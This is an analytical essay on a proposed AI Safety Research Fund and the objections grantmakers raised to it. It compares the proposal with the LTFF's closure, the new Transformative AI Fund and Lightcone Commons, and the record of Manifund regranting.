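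The website also promised to publish every grant with the reasons for it, unless the recipient asked to stay anonymous. Searches up to December 2026 found no record of any grants. The fund may still have made some, but it had not become well known. Booker had named a lack of visibility as one of the most likely causes of failure. *Funding* (2026), a directory of about 60 funders last updated in March of that year, doesn't include the fund, even though it lists several that are no longer active.

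## What grantmakers and researchers objected, and what has happened since

Three of the five people who questioned Booker in the comments, Neel Nanda, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, were Manifund regrantors who already did in their spare time roughly what Booker wanted to do full time. Kidd agreed that AI safety would need more funders in the medium to long term, and didn't want Booker to drop the project altogether. The argument was about why anyone should give to this fund and whether Booker was ready to run it.

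### Would a new fund bring in new money?

Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked on the AI Safety Research Fund's Manifund page why donors shouldn't give directly to safety organisations or to the LTFF. Nanda asked whether Booker had made grants before, had other evidence of choosing grants better than donors would, or had found a specific gap that other funders neglected.

Booker answered that the fund was a bet on raising ten times what people were then giving, by looking outside effective altruism, and that people shouldn't expect it to make better decisions. Booker thought the LTFF couldn't raise that much because longtermism doesn't interest most people and the LTFF was already overstretched. In Booker's view, effective altruists had spent years seeking money from the same pool of donors and had never seriously tried to look beyond it. If AI kept improving, Booker thought, potential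 funding could grow to a hundred or even a thousand times current giving, and billions of dollars might go to AI safety in 2027, provided that someone set up the channels early.

This leaves half of Nanda's question unanswered, because a donor who has just started to worry about AI could still give directly to a research group. EA Funds addresses that half in the case for its own new fund. It argues that individual donors mostly hear about organisations with good publicity, which need the money least, while a fund that reads thousands of applications can find obscure projects and support them at lower cost. This is a good argument for funds in general but a weaker one for a fund that hasn't started, because most of those advantages come with volume and experience. EA Funds also concedes that some well-connected donors may do better alone.

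Booker didn't say what baseline the tenfold figure used. Ten times McAleese's total for 2024 is about $1.1 billion, a hundred times is $11 billion and a thousand times is $111 billion. The last figure is implausible. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The highest estimate that EA Funds cites is $100 billion.

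The tenfold forecast looks much better now. The funder bulletin projects about $1.8 billion in 2026, sixteen times McAleese's total, though the two counts probably define safety differently. Predicting billions in 2027 is no longer strange. But the growth comes mostly from very large donors, the "whales" Booker didn't want to pursue, and it happened without Booker's fund.

Small donors have given far less. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million in 2025, at most 3 percent of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year. Longview had experienced grantmakers and accepted gifts of any size, yet nearly all of its money came from outside the fund, including through private funds for people giving more than $100,000. Booker had told Abramovitch that Longview was the existing funder they were most optimistic about.

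A good campaign might find the roughly 8,300 monthly donors Booker needed to raise $1 million a year, but a tenfold rise in the field's funding was always going to depend on rich people. The tenfold forecast implies adding $1 billion a year, which would take 8.3 million people giving $10 a month. Even if each donor gave $690 a year, the average gift to Longview's fund, it would take about 1.45 million donors, nearly 670 times as many as that fund had.

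Small donors could still be worth having because their giving may depend less on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted reported a 10 percent estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so a crash could reduce the wealth of most of the field's big donors at once. People giving $10 a month out of their salaries would be less exposed, unless the crash also brought down the rest of the economy, as some Anthropic employees apparently expect it would.

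None of this tests Booker's claim directly, because Longview's fund wasn't a mass campaign aimed at people outside effective altruism. Booker could have tested it with a small trial by spending a fixed sum on advertising and events for people with no ties to the field, asking each donor whether they had given to AI safety before, and checking a year later how many were still giving. Their plan to try several kinds of fundraising and expand the ones that worked could have produced this evidence. The AI Safety Research Fund's planning document instead mentions interest from "many prominent VCs" (venture capitalists) without naming any.

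### A new fund, or more help for the old ones?

Kidd asked about ARM, which had the same grantmakers as the LTFF but didn't limit itself to longtermist donors. Booker replied that ARM still seemed to be setting up, and feared that it would have the LTFF's capacity constraints. Kidd shared this fear, but asked why the solution was a separate fund. Helping a proven fund seemed better to Kidd, and a new one would presumably run short of money and competent grantmakers in the same way.

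Kidd then went through the possible replies. If Booker's fund could attract donors by avoiding the longtermist label, so could ARM and Manifund. If it could add grantmakers, those people could join ARM or make grants through Manifund. Kidd did suggest a way out for Booker, which was that ARM's standards might be too high for their grantmakers and that Manifund might not appeal to donors. But Kidd thought ARM's people had much more experience and a much better reputation, on average, than Booker's advisers. In Booker's place, Kidd would have done the following, in order:

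1. Ask ARM what was holding it back, and help fix that.
2. If ARM lacked good grantmakers, help it build a way to recruit them.
3. If ARM lacked money, start an AI safety version of The Life You Can Save, a charity that encourages the public to pledge and donate to effective charities, and direct the donations to ARM.
4. If nobody was driving ARM and it refused help, start by regranting on Manifund, and consider a new fund if that went well.

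Kidd thought the third idea filled a much larger gap than another grantmaker would. This was probably the best advice in the thread. Booker's most original idea was about finding donors, and their greatest weakness was inexperience in choosing grants. An organisation that only raised money would have kept the idea about donors without requiring Booker to choose grants.

Booker answered that they had already contacted ARM, and that ARM had encouraged new, separate funds. Booker had also suggested working together, but ARM wanted to settle its strategy first and told them to ask again in a few months. This reply doesn't explain how Booker's fund would have avoided the same constraints, though it suggests that ARM wasn't ready for the help Kidd wanted Booker to offer.

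A year later, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided to stop running it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons in the closing announcement. The managers had other work that they felt was more valuable. Many of the grants Parikh liked best were legally awkward or risked harming the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Other funders had also set up large programmes for work that the LTFF used to support almost alone. The managers retired the name because they thought the fund's record reflected their own judgment and a new team should earn its own reputation.

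More donations or better recruitment would have solved few of these problems. Some of the managers still make grants part time through ARM, so Kidd's plan might have worked at ARM. But Booker had reason to doubt that existing funds would grow just because someone helped them.

Past experience supported Kidd's view, though. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund had warned that projects meant to replace it tended to fail early or do less than planned. The fund had nearly closed in 2022, and many of the replacements discussed then never appeared. When it did close in 2026, two replacements were already accepting applications.

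One was the Transformative AI Fund, through which EA Funds hopes to support new projects early. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and EA Funds was hiring a full-time officer to work with Lundin. Grants will usually be below $150,000. The LTFF gave the fund about $1 million to start with, because otherwise it would have to raise money before it could support anyone or build a record, a problem Booker's fund had nobody to solve. The $1 million won't last long, since the LTFF thought its own work needed well over that amount every year.

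The other was Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders and evaluators consider the same applications every three months. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka said he expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The platform uses the S-Process, like the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if a funder with $3 million wants a project to get up to $100,000 and a funder with $1 million wants it to get up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 three to one. The smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000. The rule deals with a cause of delay that Booker hadn't discussed. Each funder would normally prefer someone else to pay first, and an applicant can wait a long time while they all hold back.

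Between them, the two answer many of Booker's complaints:

| Booker's complaint | Transformative AI Fund | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers lack time | Full-time head, with a second full-time post planned | Mostly part-time evaluators, who earn 2 percent of the money they direct |
| Replies are slow and unpredictable | Promises quick replies but gives no figures yet | Gives a date for each round |
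| Beginners and odd projects struggle | Open applications and small first grants | Open to individuals, with a four-part form |
| Decisions are opaque | Quarterly public reports, with reasons for some grants | Funders can read almost all the evaluations |
| Small donors have no easy option | Takes gifts of any size | Wants funders likely to give at least $50,000 |
| A few donors dominate | Started with LTFF money | Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the biggest funders |

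Lightcone Commons can be slow. Someone who applied by 22 August 2026 could expect an answer around 22 October. Someone who applied a day later would hear around 22 January, five months after applying, and might wait another month for the money. Booker had complained about waits of that length, although applicants who know the date can at least plan around it. Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants by mid-November. Habryka hopes most successful applicants in later rounds will get some money within two weeks, from people with budgets they can spend immediately.

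Neither organisation looks for donors outside effective altruism, which was what Booker cared about most. Anton Makiievskyi, another commenter in the thread, came closest to Kidd's suggestion, organising a $1 million round for small grants with Matt Brooks and Melissa Samworth. The team also plans a public list of projects that need money, with their funding needs, endorsements and track records. According to Manifund, Kidd and Abramovitch were among the first reviewers. Such a list would help donors who are already looking for projects, but someone still has to persuade members of the public to consider donating.

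Kidd and Booker both assumed that grantmakers' time was a serious constraint. Parikh disagrees, at least about giving away billions, and writes in the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement that "evaluator hours" are not the largest bottleneck. Parikh puts more weight on people noticing important things that others have underrated and acting decisively.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a round with more than 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours to judge them, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more, but still felt short of time and would have recommended far more money than the round had. The shortage of time was partly due to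 a rule that made evaluators deal with every application repeatedly. Lightcone Commons lets them ignore applications outside their expertise, which saves time but could leave an obscure proposal with no expert reader after the initial screening.

Time was clearly short in that round, and Parikh could still be right that hiring more people won't by itself lead to better choices. The new arrangements offer a way to test this, because the LTFF sent Lightcone Commons almost all the applications it had permission to share, and Lundin was also due to make recommendations there. A full-time grantmaker and part-time experts will therefore have judged some of the same proposals, and anyone with access to the rankings could compare them in a few years. Evidence on how quickly a full-time team replies should come sooner, as the Transformative AI Fund plans to publish its first quarterly report before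 the end of 2026.

### Should Booker have proved their judgment first?

Makiievskyi asked why Booker didn't become a Manifund regrantor, since everything was already set up and Manifund was looking for more regrantors. Chris Leong thought it would be a decent way for Booker to build credibility and test whether they were suited to the work. Booker said they were open to it, but thought Manifund couldn't grow in the way they wanted and wasn't trying to reach the same donors. They also feared that regranting would push them towards "looking good in the eyes of the other regranters" and away from what was most needed.

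Booker was right that regranting wouldn't bring in many new donors, since regrantors mostly hand out money that Manifund has already raised. But Booker had also told Nanda that strangers would need to see a track record before they trusted the fund, and the fund needed donors before it could make the grants to build one. Regranting could have let Booker build that record with Manifund's money. In its 2026 appeal, Manifund proposes starting budgets of $50,000 for less proven regrantors, twice what Booker needed in pledges to begin operating.

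The AI researcher Leo Gao has since asked Manifund for help with the logistics of very small grants, launched a programme the same day, and soon made ten grants of $10,000 each, mainly for technical safety research. Like Booker, Gao wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over. The grants total $100,000, the amount Booker hoped to raise for a launch, but Gao apparently had their own money to put in, which Booker did not.

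It is harder to judge whether regrantors copy one another. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants that 22 regrantors made to 201 projects up to mid-2026. The grants total $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each. In the latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, more than one regrantor backed 12 of the 20 best-funded projects. Four regrantors each gave $10,000 in one month to a project run by the research group Transluce. Three established organisations, Forethought, Lightcone and Apart, together received $615,000, about 30 percent of the cycle's money.

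The regrantor Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, though he admitted the money was meant for individuals doing research on scheming. This is the kind of drift Booker worried about, but it may not have come from a wish to impress anyone. Other regrantors who gave to Lightcone said it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. Several people may also back the same project because it's good, or because one small budget can't cover it.

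The same record contains some very obscure projects. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on building "standalone world-models", which no other regrantor funded. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, and $32,000 to someone spending three months moving into safety work. Apart Research, Booker's best example of why the field needed a new fund, is also quite good evidence for regranting, because regrantors rescued it. In June 2025, the month of the comment thread, they gave it $115,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo and $10,000 from Kidd.

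Manifund's appeal describes earlier successes. In 2023 regrantors gave Neuronpedia its first funding, $2,500, and it now makes research tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. The newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk was a part-time operation on $35,000 a year when it got its first outside funding from Manifund, and it now has five full-time staff. The philosopher Rob Long wasn't sure whether to ask for money at all, and an open application form would have missed Long. Becker, a regrantor who knew about the work, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

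Manifund picked these stories to raise money, and it doesn't describe the failures. Not all the successes were neglected either, since Apollo Research already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's favourite example is its 2023 grant of $143,000 to the research group Timaeus. Timaeus has since merged with a group called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its grant like an early investment that has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, more than the programme's entire budget to date. But this measures whether a bigger funder later liked the project. A regrantor aiming for that result would look for work that Coefficient Giving was likely to approve of, which is a version of the problem Booker feared.

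The case for regranting as training is stronger. Manifund has given budgets to well-known people and to some with few connections in the field. Becker began as a regrantor in 2023 and joined METR in 2025. Booker would have been trying to impress the same sort of people either way, since three of them were already questioning the fund in public. But the Long-Term Future Fund pointed out that unknown applicants on Manifund have no guarantee that someone with money will evaluate their proposals, and that the site's openness makes it hard to share anything private.

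In a fairer test of regranting, researchers would judge the work from a random sample of the 331 grants and from some proposals that every regrantor passed over, without knowing who had paid for it.
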